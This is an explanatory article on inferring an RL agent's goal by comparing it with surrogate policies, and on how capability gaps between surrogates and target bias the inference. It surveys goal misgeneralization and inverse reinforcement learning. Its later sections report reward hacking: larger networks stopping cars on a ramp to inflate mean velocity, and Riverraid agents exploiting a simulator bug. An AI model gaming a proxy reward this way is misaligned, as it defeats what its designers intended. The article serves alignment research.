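# Capability mismatch between surrogate policies and the AI agent whose goal is being inferred

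## Inferring a goal by comparing an agent with surrogate policies

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. The developers know which reward they used, but they cannot tell from that alone what the finished system pursues, because a system can score well in training by pursuing something that was only correlated with the reward there.

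One way to infer an agent's goal is to start with a list of candidate goals. For each one, an investigator builds a stand-in agent, called a *surrogate policy* (surrogate for short), whose behavior shows what pursuing that goal looks like. The investigator then observes the system under study, the *target agent*, and checks which surrogate it most resembles. This comparison is sound only to the extent that each surrogate behaves as the target would if the target had that surrogate's goal. Surrogates and targets often differ in skill, so a difference in behavior may come from skill rather than from the goal.

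### Goals, policies and skill in a small maze

Suppose an agent moves through a maze of square cells, one cell per step. The maze holds one coin and one gem. An episode (one attempt) ends when the agent picks up either object or runs out of time.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, at a junction it might give left a probability of 0.9 and right a probability of 0.1. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. The coin reward function gives 1 for the step that reaches the coin and 0 for every other step, and the gem reward function does the same for the gem. Technical work often treats a goal as just a reward function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, under which "the agent wants the coin" means "the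 agent acts as if to collect the coin reward".

The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect under a given reward function, with later rewards usually counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over chance events. With γ = 0.9, a policy that reaches the coin on the sixth step has a value of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, under the coin reward function. A policy that wanders and reaches it on the twelfth step has a value of about 0.31.

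Both policies could belong to agents that want the coin. They differ in their *planner*, which is whatever turns a goal into behavior, such as a search algorithm, a training run, or an agent's own reasoning. *Capability* is how well an agent can achieve a goal when it tries to. An agent that walks past the coin to get the gem earns nothing under the coin reward function, but it may still have been able to fetch the coin if it had tried. Capability also varies with the task. One agent may be good at finding short routes but bad at opening locked doors, and another may have the opposite strengths. An agent's *skill profile* is its capability at each kind of task, and the *capability gap* is the difference between a surrogate's skill profile and the target's.

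### The comparison in five steps

1. List the candidate goals and write each one as a reward function. For the maze these are "reach the coin" and "reach the gem". The method can only divide belief among the goals on the list, so a goal that nobody thought of receives no probability at all.

2. Build a surrogate for each goal. In a small maze a search algorithm can compute the shortest path to the coin and the shortest path to the gem. In larger settings the investigator trains one agent on each reward function.

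3. Choose a test on which the surrogates differ. If the coin and the gem lie side by side at the end of a single corridor, both surrogates walk down the corridor and the run carries no information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the point precisely for a true goal and a proxy goal, one that favors much the same behavior during training. A maze layout is "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The investigator needs a layout of the opposite kind, such as a fork with the coin on the left and the gem on the right. How far the surrogates' behavior diverges on the test is the *predicted difference*.

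4. Run the target agent and record every outcome, failures included. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to seek objects of a particular color and shape, then put them in mazes that held two objects. Over 100 episodes per pair of objects, they counted how often an agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Without the "neither" count, an agent that gets stuck is easily mistaken for one with weak preferences.

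5. Update the odds on the candidate goals by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

For two candidate goals the rule takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(behavior | coin) ÷ P(behavior | gem)

The prior odds are how much more probable the coin goal seemed than the gem goal before the test, and the *posterior odds* are the same ratio afterwards. The two probabilities on the right come from the surrogates. Suppose the coin surrogate turns left at the fork 90% of the time, the gem surrogate does so 20% of the time, and the investigator starts with even odds. One left turn by the target moves the odds to 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5 to 1 in favor of the coin. If the target turns left in three of four independent runs, the odds become 4.5³ × (0.1 ÷ 0.8), or roughly 11 to 1.

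Bayes' rule requires the probability that the target would turn left if it wanted the coin, but this calculation uses the probability that the surrogate turns left. Work reviewed in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximizes its reward optimally. If so, an optimal surrogate would represent the target accurately. For a target with ordinary, uneven skills, the surrogate's probability is an approximation of unknown quality.

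In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) carried out the whole calculation at small scale in a maze, with some allowance for imperfect skill. The maze contained four colored balloons, each a candidate goal. They solved the maze exactly for each balloon, assumed that the observed agent picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and a different move otherwise, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. They also included the possibility that the object in the maze has no goal and only reacts to the cell in front of it, which guards against selecting the least bad goal when no goal fits.

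### Goal recognition as reinforcement learning

The field that studies this problem in simulated worlds is called goal recognition. Ramírez and Geffner's influential design, from *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), uses planning software as the surrogate. For each candidate goal, the planner runs twice, once to find the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the most efficient plan that does not. The more efficient the first plan is relative to the second, the more probable the observed actions are under that goal. The method needs a hand-written model of the world and new planner runs for every new observation.

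*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) moved computation to before the agent is observed. The system learns a separate Q-table for each candidate goal. A Q-table lists an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. In the maze, the coin table would give high values to moves that lead toward the coin. Training uses a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

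After observing an actor's situations and actions, the system compares them with each goal's table. Amado and colleagues tried three measures. *MaxUtil* adds up the table's entries for the actions the actor took, and the system picks the goal with the highest total. *KL-divergence* turns the table into a policy by dividing each entry by the sum of the entries for that situation, then computes how far this policy is from one that always takes the observed actions. *Divergence Point* finds the first time the actor takes an action that the goal's policy would take with a probability of 10% or less. The later this happens, the better the goal fits.

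They tested the system on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and grid navigation, with four candidate goals per problem deliberately placed close together. With every action visible, the KL measure picked the right goal in every problem. With only 10% of the actions visible, its F-scores (a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed goals and false ones) were between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for Ramírez and Geffner's method. The ranking of the measures changed when the actor made mistakes. When half the actions were visible and the actor took a short detour, the KL measure's score on block stacking fell from 1.00 to 0.40, while MaxUtil still scored 0.90.

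Amado and colleagues stopped training the surrogate policies after 500 episodes per goal, before the value tables had converged, and described the policies as poor at solving their own tasks. Goal recognition still worked, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on weak surrogates. The capability gap was not large, though, since policies trained for 30,000 episodes produced plans that differed in length from those of the 500-episode policies by only about 5%. The observed sequences were also short, averaging around ten steps, and came from a planner that made no mistakes except the ones the experimenters inserted.

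Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), who replaced the tables with neural networks in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, say that a surrogate need not pursue its goal optimally. It only has to resemble the observed agent pursuing that goal more than it resembles the observed agent pursuing any other goal. This condition is reasonable but too weak to guarantee a correct verdict, because the recognizer compares different surrogates against the same observed behavior. Suppose the coin surrogate is clumsy and the gem surrogate is well trained. Both may satisfy the condition, but a skilled agent heading for the coin may still look more like the gem surrogate because it also moves efficiently. An investigator who doesn't know the agent's goal also can't check the condition directly, since nobody has watched the agent pursue each goal.

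### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can do badly on an unfamiliar test. In a *capability failure*, the agent stops taking useful actions. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

The best-known demonstration by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same result. Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a capability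 failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end. In conference slides, they illustrated capability failure in the same game by changing the image's contrast so that the agent could no longer make out the level properly.

The agent's running to the end of a level is consistent with several goals. It might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall that closes every level. Both goals produce the same behavior in ordinary levels, so the researchers built one with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The researchers didn't need surrogates here, because it is obvious how an agent with each goal would behave at a permeable wall. In harder settings, that prediction has to come from a surrogate, so the surrogate's skill matters.

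Langosco and colleagues also applied the agents-and-devices calculation to simulated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralizing paths came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for the capability failures. The failing agent was an easy case because it moved at random for most of its path, whereas an agent that is only worse than expected at one part of a task still looks purposeful.

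The line is harder to draw for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A model may fail a test because of the prompt's wording or the required answer format, so one failure does not prove that the model lacks the capacity.

### Why surrogates are usually weaker than the target

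Surrogates are weaker than the target mainly because of the compute needed to train them. One CoinRun training run took 200 million steps and about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Training equally strong surrogates for ten candidate goals would take about 300 hours, for an agent that plays a single video game. Langosco and colleagues considered obtaining the probabilities for Bayes' rule by training an agent on each reward function, and judged it intractable in practice. With one surrogate per goal, the total compute grows in proportion to the number of goals, so under a fixed compute budget each surrogate gets a fraction of what the target got. A single network that takes the goal as an input, like the one in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026), avoids separate training runs but has to learn every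 goal at once.

Using a faster surrogate planner makes goal inference less accurate on some tasks but not on others. Ramírez and Geffner ran the same recognition problems with an optimal planner, a planner with a time limit, and a greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found. On a block-spelling task with 10% of the actions visible, the true goal was among the top-ranked ones in 100%, 75% and 0% of problems, respectively. The average time per problem was about 1,180, 228 and 53 seconds. On a grid task, also with 10% of the actions visible, the rate was 75% with all three planners.

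In the simpler case, the surrogate is worse than the target at everything. Uneven gaps are probably more common, since a surrogate built by search or a short training run will have its own strengths, some of which may exceed the target's. Inference can also suffer when the surrogate is more efficient than the target. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a test in which the actor made needless turns before each move. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, surrogates trained to maximize reward reached an F-score of 0.57, while surrogates trained to imitate the actor reached 0.84. In another test, the actor was fully efficient but habitually took one of several equally short routes. The reward-trained surrogates scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about chance level, and the imitators scored 1.0.

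A capability gap can lead the investigator into two errors. First, the investigator may mistake a difference in skill for a difference in goal. For example, a target that wants the coin but cannot open the door in front of it may take the gem instead, and so appear to have wanted the gem. Second, the investigator may fail to foresee what a capable agent would do. A target that wants the coin may head toward the gem because it has found a shortcut to the coin that no surrogate learned, and the investigator then counts the run as evidence that it wants the gem.

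## How a wrong assumption about skill distorts the inferred goal

Suppose the gem is now in a locked room to the left of a junction, and the key is to the right. Both directions lead to the coin, but the right-hand path is slightly shorter, so the coin surrogate goes right with probability 0.6. A competent gem-seeker fetches the key first and goes right with probability 0.95. The investigator's gem surrogate was trained only briefly and never learned what the key does. It usually walks straight to the locked door, so it goes right with probability 0.2.

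The target goes right in five out of five independent runs. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives opposite verdicts depending on which gem surrogate supplies the probabilities:

| Gem surrogate | P(right) if coin | P(right) if gem | Predicted difference | Odds after five right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | (0.95 ÷ 0.60)⁵, about 10 to 1 for the gem |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | (0.60 ÷ 0.20)⁵, or 243 to 1 for the coin |

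The investigator could not have spotted the error from the design of the test, because the predicted difference was about the same in both cases, and slightly larger with the weak surrogate. The result does not look odd either, since a real coin-seeker would turn right five times in a row about 8% of the time. More runs would make the error worse, because if the target is a competent gem-seeker, each additional run multiplies the odds in favor of the coin by about 2.7 on average.

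Over many runs, Bayes' rule gives the highest probability to the candidate goal whose surrogate is closest to the target's actual behavior. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability for an action to the surrogate's, averaged over the actions the target takes. Here the target's divergence is 0.33 from the coin surrogate and 1.34 from the weak gem surrogate, so the inferred goal is the coin. The inference is right as long as the surrogate for the true goal is closer to the target than any other surrogate is. At this junction, the inferred goal switches from the gem to the coin once the gem surrogate's probability of going right drops below 0.6.

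### What behavior reveals when the agent is optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. Comparing surrogates is a version of it with a short list of possible rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an investigator can learn in the most favorable case, where the agent always acts optimally and the investigator chooses the environments.

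Some ambiguity remains however many environments the agent is observed in, because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, never changes its behavior. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and regard it as superficial, because the rewards differ only in their units. *Experimental unidentifiability* is more serious and arises when two different goals lead to the same behavior in the environments tried so far. Observing the agent in new environments can remove it.

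In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a cell y that lies on the way. Its behavior in a second maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows how much it values y relative to x.

If the investigator can design any environment, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The procedure starts with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to identify the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The investigator adjusts the gamble's probabilities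 until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real experimenters can use only a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid, in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, the best single-maze method still misjudged the value of at least one cell by more than 5. They also proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining possibilities needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

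Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that selects the most informative environment at each step and needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. They assume that the agent is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If that assumption is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal.

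Carefully chosen environments do not help much if the agent's limits are unknown. In the third maze, the agent chose y, 4 steps away, over x, 11 steps away. An agent that can only plan five steps ahead would also go to y, no matter how much it valued x. An investigator who assumes that such an agent plans optimally would underestimate how much it values x.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate skill from goal

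Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation is enough to infer both the planner and the goal without further assumptions. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π. The investigator knows the policy π perfectly and wants to recover p and R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

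Three of the resulting explanations are degenerate:

- The agent has no goal at all (its reward is always 0), and its planner outputs π regardless of the reward.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. Its planner simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it actually does, and its planner always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

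Any sensible explanation of an agent's behavior has a counterpart that reverses both the goal and the planning skill but predicts the same behavior. An agent that walks efficiently to a coin might want the coin and plan well, or it might want to avoid the coin and plan as badly as possible.

A preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the degenerate pairs or the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behavior can be run to produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as π, because a few short operations build them from it. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the original pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than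 the degenerate ones, since it has to specify all the agent's biases in detail. That argument concerns human biases and may be weaker for an artificial agent with a simple planner.

The result is less damaging to surrogate comparison than it first appears, because a list of candidate goals excludes "do whatever I do" and "avoid the coin" unless someone adds them. But the list does not settle the junction example, where the same right turns fit both a coin-seeker with a mild preference for the right-hand route and a gem-seeker that understands keys. To choose between them, the investigator builds a surrogate, which amounts to assuming a planner. With the weak surrogate, that assumption was an accident of a short training run.

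Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Someone studying an AI system can also do more than watch it, by changing its prompt (the instructions given to a language model) or by *fine-tuning* it (training it further) on a task whose reward is known. If the target quickly learns to fetch keys when rewarded for doing so, a surrogate that ignores keys is probably a poor stand-in for it. This reasoning assumes that brief fine-tuning brings out a skill the target already had rather than creating a new one, which is much easier to defend than an assumption about the whole planner.

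### Which mistakes about the planner are harmless

An investigator who has to assume some planner will want to know which mistakes matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the planners that researchers assume most often. One is the optimal planner. Another is the *Boltzmann-rational* planner, which takes better actions more often but sometimes errs:

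P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and acts optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behavior.

Skalse and Abate imagine an investigator with unlimited data who finds a reward function that reproduces the agent's policy exactly under the assumed planner. A mistake about the planner is harmless if this inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent by their weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by their stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

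If the investigator assumes an optimal planner, no mistake is harmless. If they assume a Boltzmann-rational planner, the weaker standard is met for any agent that gives every action some probability and takes the optimal actions most often. By the stronger standard, only a wrong value of β is harmless. A third common planner maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and if the investigator assumes this one, only a wrong size for the bonus is harmless by the stronger standard.

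Under the weaker standard, a clumsy agent causes no trouble if it still picks the best action more often than any other. But an agent that doesn't know what a key is for will consistently pick the wrong action, and an investigator who overlooks this can infer the wrong goal. The weak gem surrogate has the same defect, since its most frequent action at the junction is one a competent gem-seeker almost never takes.

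But even pure clumsiness can mislead an investigator who compares a fixed list of goals. Suppose the surrogates are both competent, but the target is a clumsy gem-seeker that turns right only 65% of the time. After 13 right turns in 20 runs, the odds are more than 5,000 to 1 in favor of the coin, because 65% is much closer to the coin surrogate's 60% than to the gem surrogate's 95%. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not apply here because it lets the inferred reward take any size, while this investigator's gem reward is fixed. Under a Boltzmann-rational planner, a clumsy agent behaves just like a reliable agent that cares less about the gem, so a reward that can vary in size can shrink to match the behavior. Averaging over levels of reliability, as Orseau and colleagues did, solves this problem but makes the result less decisive, since a careful coin-seeker and a clumsy gem-seeker turn right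 about equally often.

If the investigator has to guess β, a low guess seems safer than a high one. In the gridworld experiments of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality generally did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when β was set below the demonstrator's true value. A surrogate that allows for mistakes assigns some probability to every action, so one unexpected action does not rule out the true goal.

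Mistakes about how the agent discounts future rewards, or about what it believes its actions do, are harmful under all three planners. The reason is a transformation called *potential shaping*. Suppose the agent gains a bonus when it enters a room and loses it, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. The gain and loss cancel out, so the bonus never changes the agent's behavior, however large it is. But they cancel for only one discount factor. If an investigator assumes a slightly different one, a remainder is left over, and with a large enough bonus it can outweigh the agent's real goal.

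Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far wrong assumptions about an agent can distort the reward inferred from its behavior. Their distance between reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the agent's assumed beliefs about what its actions do, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, where the two are nearly unrelated. Small errors in the policy itself can be even worse. When rewards differ very little between outcomes, a Boltzmann-rational planner acts almost randomly whether it is pursuing a goal or its opposite, so a tiny change in the observed action probabilities can reverse the inferred goal.

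These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and a short list of candidate goals may include none of the reward functions that produce them. Skalse and Abate give an example in their earlier paper. If every candidate rewards just one particular step, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong value can be harmless. The coin goal has this form if the agent can enter the coin's cell from only one side, but a goal that trades off several rewards at different distances does not.

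### How quickly the error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether the inferred reward gets steadily closer to the truth as the planner model improves. They wrote about robots that learn what people want, so their "human model" corresponds to the surrogate and their human demonstrator to the target.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they construct a demonstrator whose action probabilities are almost identical to the model's in every situation and for every reward. Yet the inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. In one example, the demonstrator prefers low numbers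 but greatly overvalues actions in a tiny interval around 1. If the investigator sees only the action 1, the inferred preference is for high numbers. Hong and colleagues designed these demonstrators to mislead the inference, and they consider such cases unlikely in practice.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameter θ increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Under this condition,

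expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence between the demonstrator and the model is averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the error. The condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is optimal when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

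They also bound the divergence caused by a demonstrator's false beliefs about what its actions do. This bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, so it becomes very loose for agents that plan far ahead. In their gridworlds, with γ = 0.98, five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound is 75,000 times the error in the believed probabilities. An error of 0.01 would therefore allow a divergence of up to 750. The weak gem surrogate's divergence was 1.34, and that was enough to reverse the verdict. The bound supports the idea that better models help, but it is too loose to show that a particular surrogate is good enough.

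The experiments are more encouraging. In the gridworlds, a distant goal was worth more than a nearby waypoint, and the demonstrator either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tried to infer the pad's location from demonstrators whose training they had stopped early, so the near-optimal model was more skilled than the agent it represented. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

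Finally, the researchers collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred location became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted their model from near-optimal play toward the people's actual play.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 does not change the goal, but under this measure the new reward is far from the original. Two opposite goals with tiny rewards count as close together. Skalse and Abate also criticize the log-concavity condition as opaque, since nobody has established how often it holds. Both objections are fair, but they affect the theorem more than the experiments, where θ had a direct meaning, such as the position of a landing pad.

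The disagreement is mostly about which cases matter. Small errors are dangerous in the worst case but had mild effects in the few realistic cases that Hong and colleagues tried. An investigator can't use either finding to determine whether a given surrogate is close enough to the target.

### When the surrogate plans better than the target

The surrogate in the junction example was too weak, but one that is too strong can also reverse the verdict. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) demonstrated this with simulated people. They started from the equation that an optimal planner solves and changed one part at a time. For example, one simulated person planned only a few steps ahead, another was overly optimistic about chance events, and another chose actions with some noise. Because they had set the true reward themselves, they could check every inference against it.

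In one gridworld, an agent that looked at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward at the bottom and ignored a reward at the top that was beyond that range. An observer who assumed Boltzmann-rational planning wrongly inferred that the two rewards were of similar value, because a near-rational agent would take that path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. The agent's choice carried no information about the top reward.

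Errors of this kind were common and large. When the observer assumed Boltzmann-rational planning with β = 10 but the agent had some other limitation, the observer's inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept the prior odds. Elhadad and colleagues' test with needless turns is a milder case of the same problem.

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knows an agent's limitation can sometimes learn more from it than from a perfectly rational agent. They tested this in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact probability of each reward function. Seven of the eight limitations they tried made the agent more informative than a rational one at some level of severity, and the advantage grew with more data. Extreme levels often made the agent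 less informative.

A rational agent's behavior can reveal little about its goal, because many goals have the same best action. In a 5-by-5 gridworld, a rational agent always took a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second reward elsewhere was worth 1 or 0. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the second reward when it was worth 1 and ignored it when it was worth 0, so an observer who knew its planning horizon could tell the two cases apart.

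The same effect appeared in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into another lane and an observer tried to infer which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged similarly whatever the weight. Those who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if the weight was high enough. After watching a driver with a 3-step horizon, the observer gave the true weight a typical probability of about 0.50. This fell to 0.44 for a 5-step horizon and 0.25, no better than chance, for a 7-step horizon. The observer knew the exact horizon in each case, but an investigator studying an unfamiliar AI system would not have that information.

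Approximate knowledge of the agent's limitations was often enough to avoid the worst errors. When the observer assumed the right kind of limitation but the wrong severity, the inferences were in many cases much better than under the Boltzmann-rational assumption. Confusing a fixed planning horizon with steep discounting, both forms of short-sightedness, also distorted the inferences less than ignoring short-sightedness entirely. For someone building surrogates, identifying the kind of limitation the target has may therefore be more important than measuring its severity precisely.

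Finding the kind of limitation is harder, because Chan and colleagues chose the limitations themselves. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one, but Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an early attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

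## How a more capable agent pursues the same goal by other means

In the locked-room example, only the competent gem-seeker knew what a key was for. A larger difference in capability can lead agents with the same goal to use entirely different strategies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different capability on the same reward function and comparing their behavior.

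### One reward function at several levels of capability

Pan and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on the reward function its designers wrote but fails to do what they wanted. For each task, the researchers wrote a true reward, which expresses the designers' wishes, and at least one *proxy reward*, a flawed substitute. They trained the agents on the proxy alone. For goal inference, the proxy is a candidate goal, and the agents are surrogates for the same goal that differ in skill. A drop in the true reward matters here only because it reveals a change in behavior.

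The four simulated environments were a highway where the agent drives some of the cars, an epidemic where it tightens or loosens social distancing rules, a patient with type 1 diabetes to whom it gives insulin, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. Of the nine proxies, four gave a consideration too little weight, four measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

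| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Did behavior change abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards mean velocity instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
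| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards surviving without shooting instead of scoring points | No | No |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. As checks, they also varied how long the agent trained, how finely it could control its actions, and how accurate its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of the five cases where true reward fell, it fell suddenly at some network size and the agent's behavior changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

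The result can depend on which capability changes. With the smooth-movement proxy in Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although Pan and colleagues list that proxy as harmless.

### The highway merge

In one of the traffic tasks, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the few self-driving ones. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is mean velocity.

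Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Large networks stop the self-driving cars so that they never merge. Stopping gets a higher reward because it keeps the mean velocity higher. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone slows to 27 meters per second, the mean velocity is 27. If it stops and the other 20 continue at 30, the mean is 600 ÷ 21, or about 28.6. The stopped car's passengers never arrive, so the average commute gets much longer.

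Suppose an investigator is studying the large network without knowing which reward its developers used. The candidate goals are high mean velocity and short commutes, and the investigator can train only small surrogates, which merge under either goal. The predicted difference in behavior is therefore close to zero, so the investigator would probably discard the test as uninformative. Yet the test would distinguish the goals very well for a capable agent, which would stop under one and merge under the other.

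If the investigator runs the test anyway, the target stops on the ramp, which neither surrogate predicted. Under the rule Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun, this would count as a capability failure because the agent got stuck. Alternatively, suppose the list of goals also includes avoiding collisions, and that goal's surrogate waits on the ramp in 60% of runs while the velocity surrogate waits in 2%. A single run in which the target waits would then move even odds to 30 to 1 in favor of collision avoidance. Both readings would be wrong, because the target is pursuing mean velocity and doing it better than the velocity surrogate did.

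An investigator could make a similar mistake in the epidemic task, where the proxy balances public health against the economy and ignores the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed clear signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks did better on both health and the economy. An investigator whose surrogates wait for visible infections could wrongly conclude from the early restrictions that the target values health far more than the economy.

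### Where more capability changed less

In the second Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally maneuvered better, shot less and survived much longer. They also scored more points, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. Small surrogates would have been a roughly accurate guide to a large agent's behavior here, since the larger networks used the same strategy more skillfully.

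Some agents found an unanticipated way to survive without shooting or flying anywhere. They used a bug in the simulator that could hold the plane at the beginning of the level while the game continued.

The diabetes task falls in between. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more than the smaller networks' treatment. There was no sudden shift, so an investigator with surrogates of several sizes might have extrapolated the trend. For the four phase transitions, surrogates at several levels of capability help only if at least one is beyond the threshold.

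### Why weak agents give little warning

Checking whether two rewards are correlated may not reveal that optimizing one lowers the other. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs, once for agents less than 1% of the way through training and once for agents at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward. Two candidate goals can therefore look almost interchangeable in a weak surrogate's runs and still require different behavior from a strong agent.

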